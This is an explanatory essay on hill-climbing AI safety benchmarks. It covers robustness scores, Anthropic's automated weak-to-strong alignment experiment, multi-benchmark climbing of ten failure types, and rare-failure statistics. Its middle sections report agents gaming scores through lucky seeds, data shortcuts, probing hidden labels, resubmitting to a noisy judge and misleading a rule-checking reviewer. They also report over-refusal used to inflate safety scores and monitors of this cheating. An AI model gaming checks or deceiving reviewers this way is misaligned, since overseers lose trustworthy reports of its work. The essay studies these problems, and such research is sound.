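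Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes is "necessary but not sufficient" for security. It is necessary because an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too. A low score is therefore a bad sign for any classifier that has to face attackers, but a high score is only weak evidence that it is safe. Even the best score isn't high by security standards. An attacker who stays within the limit can still make the top-scoring model mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise label correctly, so someone trying to get a single image past a filter could try several.

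### What researchers can still use

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the toy problem of defending against small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigor. Its coauthors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many defenses. The group expected the field's newer work on language models to go worse, because researchers there can't define a successful attack as precisely.

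This is a harsh verdict on a score that rose by 30 points, but it is fair if the goal was a classifier that attackers can't fool. The work did produce a much better way to test defenses. Before 2020, a reader had little chance of telling a real defense from a broken one. Now anyone can run AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein recommend as a minimum test and which would have exposed most of the failures in their study before publication. Researchers also still try to break other people's defenses, as the adaptive attacks on MeanSparse show.

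Researchers also kept adversarial training, a method that withstood the attacks that defeated most of its rivals. Later teams could build on it because they knew its gains were real. RobustBench offers more than 80 trained models for free. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers have used robust classifiers to study how networks make decisions and to prepare networks for new tasks, and these classifiers also resist some kinds of image change that they weren't trained on. A classifier can be useful in these ways even if no real attacker would obey the 8/255 limit.

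Rando and colleagues themselves defend narrow problems of this kind. A precise limit lets researchers compare methods and build on earlier results, and they think a field that can't solve a carefully defined problem is unlikely to solve a vague one. They object to confusing the aim of protecting real systems with the aim of understanding why networks fail. Researchers who want to protect a real system should study the attacks it will face, even if those are messy and hard to score, while those who want to understand failures can learn more from an artificial problem with a reliable score. They ask researchers to state in every paper which aim it serves, so that readers can judge it by the right standard.

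## Do methods found by climbing a score work outside the testbed?

Robustness researchers needed years to find out which of their gains were real. AI agents can now hill-climb a score in days. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how nine agents raised one alignment score almost to its maximum. The team then tested a few of the agents' methods on other tasks and on one of Anthropic's commercial models.

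### A weak teacher for a strong student

Developers train AI models partly by having people judge their answers. If models come to know more than their judges, the judges will approve some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Researchers can't test that situation directly yet, so they imitate it with two models. A small model, the teacher, stands in for the human judges and labels training examples, making many mistakes. A larger model, the student, stands in for the more capable future system and learns from those labels.

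The student is a large model that has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so the teacher's labels may only need to show it which task to do. It may then do the task better than the teacher can, though it might instead just copy the teacher's mistakes.

Researchers measure this with performance gap recovered, or PGR. They train another copy of the student on correct labels, which gives a ceiling, and calculate how much of the distance to that ceiling the weakly taught student covered. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on the same problem, uses the formula

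PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher labels 60% of test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that reproduces the teacher's answers, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0. PGR is calculated the same way as headroom closed, with the teacher's score as the baseline and the ceiling as the optimum. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get one question in five wrong.

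Wen and colleagues chose this problem partly because it is outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score any proposed solution against known answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Even this one can be scored this way only in a simulation. If people ever have to supervise a system that knows more than anyone, they won't have the correct labels needed to calculate PGR.

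### Five days of climbing

The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Both were openly available Qwen models. The team picked them because the student was much more capable, the teacher still did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours.

Each of the three tasks had two possible labels. In the chat task, the model decided which of two chatbot replies was better. In the math and coding tasks, it decided whether a math answer or a piece of code was correct. The agents hill-climbed only on the chat task. The team kept math and coding for checking, because the agents found too many ways to solve those tasks without learning anything from the teacher.

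To get a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. One method trains the student only on the labels the teacher was most confident about. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own workspace, with the correct labels removed, and could share code and findings with the others. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

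Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. Most are ways of deciding how far to trust each of the teacher's labels.

| What the method does | PGR on the chat task |
|---|---|
| Finds a pattern in the student's activations that seems to separate true from false, favors examples where it agrees with the teacher, then nudges the student toward confident answers that don't depend on the order of the replies | 0.93 |
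| Estimates how unreliable each label is and combines it with the student's own opinion before training | 0.78 |
| Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the way the student already groups the examples | 0.75 |
| Trains first on the labels the teacher is surest of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Softens the labels that the student finds hardest to learn | 0.62 |

The comparison with people is a little unfair. The two researchers only tuned known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. *takes on automating alignment*, a forum post from April 2026, suggests that people could have outperformed the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but much of the advantage of using agents is that they can run so many experiments cheaply.

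The 0.97 also isn't strictly a held-out result, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, because the server graded every submission on the same test questions and the agents could submit as often as they liked. We have to look at the other tasks to learn whether the agents had found anything general.

### From chat to math and code

The team applied two of the agents' methods to math and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust settings, but not to add or remove parts of a method.

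The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The coding score is half the chat score, but about double that of the best human-tuned method. The other method reached 0.75 on math and made performance worse on coding. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, and these were much less accurate for code.

The best method's success on math and coding is good evidence that it doesn't depend on quirks of the chat data. The agents never hill-climbed on those tasks with it, and judging a proof or a program is quite different from judging a chat response. But both tasks used the same two models and the same two-way choice as the chat task, so little changed except the subject. The team also tested only two methods, which is too few to estimate how often such methods carry over.

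No one could have predicted the failure on coding from the chat scores alone, but someone who understood what the second method depended on could have predicted it by checking the untrained student's answers on code. This supports Ngo's view that researchers need to understand their methods, although here they could gain that understanding by studying a method that hill-climbing had produced.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

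The team also tried one method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies were more helpful. Their best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Because they report the best of the configurations they tried, even that gain may be partly luck.

Accounts differ on which method the production trial used. Anthropic's shorter account calls it the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, says much the same. But Wen and colleagues, who give the technical details, identify it as the second method in the table above, with a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, the trial didn't test the method that reached 0.97. The Decoder's headline says the results "vanished in production", which is too broad a claim to base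 on one trial of a lower-scoring method. Still, nobody has shown that any of the agents' methods improves a production model.

This method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's opinion. To get that opinion, Wen and colleagues had the untrained model choose between replies A and B with a single token, and measured how strongly it preferred one. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The team suspects that the problem was how they asked the question and that the method itself is sound. They hadn't tried letting the model reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the text of each reply.

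This explanation is plausible, and it fits the failure on coding, where the other method also lacked a good enough signal from the student. But the team came up with it after seeing the result and hasn't tested it. Trying the remaining alternatives would be a fairly easy way to test it. If the model's preferences became much stronger and the method still didn't help, the explanation would be wrong.

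Whether or not this explanation is right, the team concludes that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on, and work elsewhere only if those features are present. Small models can also make good ideas look bad, as one did with Ren and colleagues' honesty training. Methods based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed in the experiment because the models weren't capable enough, and might work on larger ones. So agents that hill-climb on small models will keep some methods that don't scale up and drop others that would.

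A production team also cares about what PGR doesn't measure, such as whether a method runs efficiently on the company's hardware and fits its existing systems. Wen and colleagues expect these less clear-cut goals to make automated research harder at production scale, even for problems with a gradable outcome.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the high scores came from shortcuts in the data. On the math task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On the coding task, the team had collected solutions from many different language models so that no single model's style would be a giveaway. An agent grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Agents also ran the code against tests they wrote. These are all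 reasonable ways to label the data, but none of them shows how to learn from a weak teacher.

Agents also picked lucky random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, so the same method gets slightly different scores with different seeds. Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.70 and its measured score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. An agent that tries 100 seeds and submits them all will get a best score of about 0.75 on average, without improving the method. In the most extreme case, an agent used the highest-scoring model to train the next one, tried many seeds again, and repeated the cycle. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing individual predictions and seeing how the score changed.

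Anthropic says it found and disqualified the entries that relied on hacks like these. The best method's 0.94 on math is also a reason to think its chat score wasn't mainly luck. But none of the researchers had predicted any of the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

The team found that limiting how often agents can submit worked as a remedy only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of climbing. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. A cap of ten would also remove most of the feedback hill-climbing depends on. And it does little to stop agents from exploiting shortcuts in the data, since an agent may need only one or two submissions to confirm that a shortcut works.

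Testing on questions from a different source didn't reliably catch the shortcuts either. Each task had a second test set with questions that were harder or came from other collections, and in math and coding the shortcuts worked on those too. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents hill-climb on several datasets and then testing their methods on new ones. Chen and colleagues' later experiment on ten alignment failures largely followed this plan.

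*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the AI safety organization Arcadia Impact, describes similar behavior in runs where four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours. In one run, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done useful work, until a closer look showed that one had submitted more than ten near-copies of the same entry in a row to exploit noise in the score. In another, the agents were supposed to improve a blog post with new evidence, and an AI judge graded the result. They soon noticed that the judge was inconsistent and began resubmitting the same post until it happened to get a high mark. They mostly kept doing this after the researchers intervened.

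A commenter on Arcadia Impact's post had tried to prevent this by telling Claude that only a hidden test set counted and not to overfit to the visible score. Claude still spent its last 13 submissions on the same algorithm with different seeds. A hidden test set can show the researcher that the extra submissions achieved nothing, but it may not stop agents from wasting effort on them.

### Has the bottleneck moved to evaluation?

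Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. In their view, researchers should look for data, models and scores that agents can climb without overfitting, and agents can do the rest. Anthropic is more cautious, writing that evaluation "could become" the core bottleneck. It suggests that agents may not need good research taste if they can try enough ideas, and some of the agents' successes came in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

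The experiment supports this for problems like weak-to-strong supervision. The agents found plenty of methods for $18,000, and most of the difficulties came from the tests. But the team also contributed to the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples. Nine agents without these directions soon converged on a few ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline. The agents also did worse with more detailed guidance, whether it was a fixed workflow they had to follow or a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

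People chose the problem, built the datasets, decided what to measure, proposed directions and threw out the cheating entries. If they had not thrown out those entries, some of the winning methods might have been worthless. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, understated people's role when he wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful part they played in this research.

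Evidence from more open-ended projects suggests that agents struggle with more than evaluation design. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that agents can't hill-climb to a set of hypotheses or a decision about what evidence would settle a question. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the originals then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections.

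The agents in that study proposed research directions that closely resembled those of the human authors, but they judged evidence poorly. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and when AI reviewers criticized the design, they added caveats instead of changing it. They also left more than half of their budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but a second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Wen and colleagues may therefore be right that ideas are becoming easy to generate, but too optimistic about how much of the remaining work researchers can finish before the agents start, because open-ended research requires someone to keep judging the evidence throughout.

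Even with a score to climb, agents mostly make conventional improvements. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that agents improved the starting method on all 20 of its scientific benchmarks, and describes their work as "auto-engineering, not auto-research". Claude Opus 4.6, which had the largest average gain at 10.4%, relied on changes such as bigger models and longer training. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of seven leading models on 36 long tasks, found that they behaved more like engineers optimizing a system than like independent researchers. The stranger methods in the weak-to-strong experiment may therefore not be typical of what agents produce.

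If evaluation is the bottleneck, agents might help with that too. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks of research skill and revise them over ten rounds. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent built alone, which made it useless for measuring progress. Claude scored 83.1 when a person had described in one sentence what the benchmark should test, and 65.9 when the agent had been given detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources. AI reviewers also caught the agent making basic errors, such as leaving the answers in files that it gave to the models being tested. The scores are only a rough comparison, because a hard benchmark isn't necessarily a good one and the agent that worked alone also picked its own subject. But they suggest that designing evaluations still takes a good deal of human thought.

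Arcadia Impact had a more encouraging result when it asked agents to plant a hidden behavior in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. The agents reached the maximum official score almost immediately, then built their own harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They did the same when the team repeated the run. The team considers this by far its most successful task, and thinks the agents did better work because they could no longer raise the official score.

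In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are more worried about agents that write their own metrics. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether a solution is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Climbing PGR is a crisp task, but deciding whether PGR is any guide to the safety of a future system is a fuzzy one, and human judgment on such questions may be consistently wrong. People currently have to make that decision, and also have to judge whether agents are improving the thing they care about or only its proxy. If agents design the metrics as well, any flaw in a metric will spread to all the research that optimizes it.

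The agents' methods may also get harder to check. For now, Wen and colleagues can understand the methods in far less time than they would need to think of them. But they expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that people struggle to verify. At that point, they write, "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing." They suggest training agents to explain their work clearly.

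They hope weak-to-strong supervision will eventually solve the fuzzy problems too. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train AI judges for questions with no answer key, such as whether a research plan is good. The difficulty with such plans, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that researchers can confirm a method works on math and code, where they have the correct labels, but can't directly measure whether it still works on a task where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

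## Does climbing several benchmarks at once change behavior that none of them measures?

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, including Wen, applied the advice about climbing several datasets to ten kinds of misbehavior. For each kind, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to raise a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The team then checked whether the model also behaved better in tests the agents hadn't climbed.

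A trick that fits only one benchmark should fail on another with a different style. The jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests by adding a string of text to the end, asking the model to play a character, or rewording the request, and a method had to help against all three.

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but never saw the test questions. They also weren't allowed to write the training answers themselves or take them from any larger model. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before training and rejected methods that broke these rules. Most methods therefore trained the small model on its own filtered outputs.

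### Why one neglected benchmark sinks the score

The agents climbed the geometric mean of the fractions of headroom closed on each benchmark (the nth root of the product of n fractions). This score is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve, and much lower if one barely improves. If a method closes 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is about 54%, but the geometric mean is only 19%. Raising the third benchmark from 1% to 10% would lift the score to 40%, while raising one of the others from 80% to 89% would add less than a point. An agent therefore gains most by working on the benchmark where its method does worst.

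The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was 26.4%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third. An ordinary average of the three would have been about 36%, making the weak result easier to miss.

The geometric mean also magnifies noise when one fraction is close to zero. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each, so a measured accuracy can easily be off by three or four points. If a method has barely moved one benchmark, a lucky result there can raise its overall score a lot.

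### What improved

The agents raised the score for all ten failures, though by very different amounts.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out test | Headroom closed by the winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in text-based games | 96% |
| Deception | States something it believes is false when pressured | New incentives to deceive | 82% |
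| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Agents that use tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Scenes with two people, in new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Cases under a European privacy law | 57% |
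| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Unseen games from a collection used in climbing | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries for consistency | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | Longer conversations built on false premises | 26% |

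For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The weak-to-strong methods did worse, since one of the two that Wen and colleagues tried on coding reduced performance.

The held-out tests weren't equally demanding, because some were more similar to the climbed benchmarks than others. The power-seeking test used new games from the same collection as the climbed ones, and the privacy test was another part of a benchmark that the agents had climbed. The prompt-injection test differed more, because it gave the model control of tools. All the held-out benchmarks come from published work, so the agents may have known of them from training or web searches, although the agents' instructions never mentioned these benchmarks.

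Chen and colleagues also chose each held-out test to probe the same mechanism as the climbed benchmarks. For example, they distinguish between a model that lies under pressure and one that lies because someone told it to. The deception agents targeted lying under pressure, and their held-out test measured it too. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that climbing several benchmarks can change a behavior in settings that none of them covers, but it doesn't test whether reducing one kind of dishonesty reduces another.

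The winning deception method doesn't depend on the wording of MASK, which suggests why a gain might carry over. It trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. Some training examples come in pairs that differ only in that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, such as a wrong capital city. The model learns to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. Without the true examples, it might learn to contradict whatever the user adds. The agents also included harmless formatting requests so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore added instructions in general.

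The team then applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the held-out gains remained. Some of these models came from a different developer, which makes the result more convincing, but even the largest was still small, at 14 billion parameters.

Petri's behavioral audits were the most independent test, because nobody had used them to choose a method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. It held conversations of one, three or five turns and rated the worst behavior in each from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

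The improvement was much larger for prompt injection than for deception. In three-turn audits, the winning prompt-injection method lowered the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The winning deception method lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way, even though it had closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. For both failures, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audits as the winner. The judge scored only the worst moment, which makes the audit stricter than a benchmark average, but it did so for both failures. Judging by the benchmark scores alone, a developer would have thought the two problems were about equally close to solved.

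In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated two of the runs but let agents train only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, the best of these methods closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the best method from the ordinary run, but in the audits it did worse than that method and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the best methods from both runs closed 41%, but the surprising one was far safer in the audits. So even a score built from several benchmarks can rank two methods wrongly or miss a large difference between them.

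### What happened when agents climbed one benchmark

To test whether the mix of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents climb a single prompt-injection benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. The other two benchmarks in the original set come from an online game about attacking and defending prompts. The method closed 2.0% of the headroom on one and −11.9% on the other, meaning the model became easier to attack than before training. This method would have scored zero under the geometric mean.

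Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned the surface features of one benchmark. But their chart also includes InjecAgent, the held-out test for prompt injection, where the method closed 69.4% of the headroom. They leave this result out of their discussion. The method failed on two unseen benchmarks and did very well on a third, so its gains carried over unpredictably.

The InjecAgent result also weakens the main experiment a little. That experiment held out only one benchmark for each failure, and a researcher who checked this method with InjecAgent alone would have called it a success. The audits partly make up for this, but it would be safer to hold out two or three benchmarks that differ from each other as much as the climbed ones do.

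The team ran a larger version of the test on jailbreaks, with three groups of eight agents. Each group climbed a different benchmark.

| Benchmark climbed | Headroom closed there by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |

The team tested each group's winner on three scores that it hadn't climbed. The average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. In every case one score rose and two fell.

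That average is harder to interpret than it looks because one of the three scores, according to Chen and colleagues, is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, which measures over-refusal, not resistance to jailbreaks. A winner could have become better at resisting attacks and more reluctant to answer harmless questions, and the average would hide both changes. Still, two of the three scores fell for each winner, so at least one of the other jailbreak benchmarks must have fallen each time, and none of the winners improved on jailbreaks generally.

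These tests cover only two of the ten failures, and the single-benchmark jailbreak groups were larger than the original team. Nobody has yet compared otherwise identical teams climbing one, two, three and four benchmarks to see how the benefit grows. But the results are clear enough to support Chen and colleagues' advice to climb as many benchmarks as possible, since researchers can't easily tell beforehand which one would have been enough.

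### Scoring better by refusing more

A model that refuses everything will never comply with a jailbreak. In the single-benchmark runs, the team rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. Without this check, the agents' leaderboards would have favored models that refuse too often to be useful. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

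Adding safety benchmarks doesn't solve this problem if refusing improves the score on all of them. Chen and colleagues saw this when they ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The agents hill-climbed on a Petri audit that rated ten kinds of harm at once, including deception, sexual content, emotional reliance on the chatbot and help with dangerous activities.

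The team adjusted the geometric mean for these runs. The untrained models were already close to safe on most of the ten ratings, so a method could easily leave one of them unchanged and score zero. If a method improves k of the ten ratings, its score is

score = (k / 10) × the geometric mean of the headroom closed on those k

A method that closes half the headroom on one of the ten ratings and changes nothing else gets 5%, while a method that closes 20% of the headroom on every rating gets 20%.

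The team also added checks for ways to get a good rating without becoming safer. A model that produces gibberish never says anything harmful, so one check was for very short or repetitive text. Another rejected models that remarked more often that they were being tested, though a model that recognized an audit without saying so would pass. Other checks covered over-refusal and significant declines in any of the ten ratings.

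On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6%. The best method overall scored 48.0%, but it failed the over-refusal check.

| Type of harm | Headroom closed, best accepted method | Headroom closed, best rejected method |
|---|---|---|
| Help with dangerous activities | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
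| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The rejected method did better on nine of the ten ratings, all except child safety. Over-refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on this model and 84 of the 90 on the larger one. On the larger model, the four highest-scoring submissions also became significantly worse at grade-school math.

In these runs, the agents rarely had to make one kind of harm significantly worse to reduce another. About a third of the submissions on the 32-billion-parameter model improved all ten ratings, as did well over half of those on the larger model. Most of the trade-offs were between overall safety and willingness to help, as Desai and colleagues' comparison of refusal and over-refusal tests would suggest.

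The winning model barely passed the over-refusal check. The check set a limit of 1.024 on a scale from 1 to 10, and rejected a model only if its whole confidence interval was above that limit. The winner was rated 1.047, with an interval that started exactly at 1.024. It therefore probably refuses slightly more than the untrained model, which was rated 1.011. The increase is tiny, but we should expect it, because agents that submit hundreds of methods and keep the highest score that passes will tend to end up at the edge of what the checks permit.

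### What else the training changed

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged general ability. They tested for this with 300 exam questions from MMLU, 200 math problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. A method failed if its confidence interval on any of the three was entirely below the untrained model's.

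With so few questions, the intervals are wide, and the check usually misses a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods left exam knowledge mostly intact, but the reward-hacking winner lost 10 points on math. Instruction-following fell for all ten winners. The winners for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination lost 9.5 to 12 points on it, close to the most the check would allow.

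Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten is much harder to explain that way, even though some of the runs started from the same model. If the held-out gains are convincing because they appeared for all ten failures, the losses in instruction-following are just as convincing. Climbing several benchmarks at once changed behavior that none of them measured, and some of that behavior got worse.

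Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse, and that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't test. A larger test would be practical because the team would only need to run it on the ten winners, not all 1,601 methods. Using four times as many questions would halve the margin of error. The team could also add instruction-following to the scores that agents try to raise, so that they had a reason to protect it.

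### How often the agents cheated

After the runs, AI monitors read the full record of each attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner.

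This result looks much better than the weak-to-strong experiment, where agents worked out hidden labels and found shortcuts in the data. The design probably explains part of the improvement. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and saw only overall scores, so they had less to exploit.

The 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might try harder. People would have trouble finding what the monitors missed. According to *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a single run at Arcadia Impact produces a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy code changes, and researchers who read them often get the wrong impression.

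Claude models also did nearly all the checking. Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, and Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the audits. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make more correlated mistakes than people do. If Claude models share a blind spot about honesty, an agent could exploit it by accident and the judge might not notice. Repeating the audits with another company's model as the judge would be a simple way to look for such a blind spot.

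### Were the agents better than people?

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented the 30 ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of climbing. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the headroom, compared with 67% for the agents. For sycophancy, it closed 12%, compared with 26% for the agents.

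The comparison favors the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The people had to guess every detail in advance and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while a team of agents usually made about 150 attempts and reported the best. Luck may explain a little of that best result.

The deception results suggest that revision accounted for much of the agents' advantage over the human researchers. The best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question, and both used the model's own answers. They differed mainly in their refinements. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is probably an average over all the submitted ideas, because the best one that passed the capability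 check closed at least half the gap. A fairer comparison would let people revise their ideas for a few days with the same evaluator.

Human ideas didn't help the agents much as starting points either. In 30 runs, the team gave the agents one researcher's idea to implement and improve, and these agents scored about the same as agents that chose their own direction. In a test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the added variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Wen and colleagues had found that varied starting directions helped a great deal on weak-to-strong supervision. The results may differ because researchers have already published good recipes for common problems like sycophancy. The agents read this literature before they started, and 98% of their sycophancy methods followed a single published approach.

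For well-studied failures, agents seem good at adapting known methods quickly and cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. People still chose the failures and the benchmarks, and the agents can't hill-climb without a benchmark.

### Training a version of Claude Opus 4.8

The models in the main experiment were far weaker than the agents training them. If AI companies use agents to align their next models, the agents may be weaker than the models they train. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability (158 to Sonnet's 156). The checkpoint had received some training on alignment data, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models.

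Sonnet could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. The score came from a Petri audit covering all ten failures together, and the team rejected any version that became significantly worse on one of them, refused more harmless requests or showed more awareness of being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 datasets. Training on the best one, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. Anthropic's full alignment training had closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

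In the main experiment, the audit was a check that no agent had climbed. Here Sonnet climbed the audit score itself, and Chen and colleagues report no separate held-out test. The 65% is therefore evidence that Sonnet can raise a Petri score on a leading model, but much weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The single-benchmark runs are a reason for caution about this result, although an audit that invents its own scenarios should be harder to overfit than a fixed list of questions.

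For the same reason, the seven-point difference from the released model doesn't mean that Sonnet's 2,400 examples did almost as much as Anthropic's training. Sonnet targeted this audit and kept the best of its attempts, while Anthropic had to prepare a model for everything users might ask, including problems outside the ten failures. Chen and colleagues note that published training pipelines for other models used between 300,000 and 1.4 million examples, but those pipelines had broader aims too.

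The team could learn more by auditing both versions of Opus with scenarios and a judge that Sonnet hadn't climbed, and by testing them on the public benchmarks from the main experiment. They would also need to continue training the model, because developers use extensive reinforcement learning to improve models at other tasks, and Chen and colleagues haven't tested whether any of their safety gains would survive it.

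## Can better scores lower the risk of a catastrophe?

The most capable models might be just as likely to cause a catastrophe even if all the gains Chen and colleagues measured survived further training and carried over to them. With those gains, the models would lie and flatter less, and would more often ignore instructions hidden in their data.

Skeptics have four main reasons to doubt that better scores can lower the risk of a catastrophe. Benchmarks count common, mild failures, while a catastrophe may come from a rare, severe one. There may be no benchmark for the failure that causes the catastrophe. A capable model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. And researchers can safely collect only indirect evidence, so someone has to judge what it implies about a catastrophe.

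### Rare failures and small tests

The safety benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used had about 200 examples each on average. That is enough to measure a failure that happens one time in five, but not one that happens one time in 100,000. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that testers see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

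(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If people used the model a million times, it could fail up to 10,000 times.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
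| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show this.

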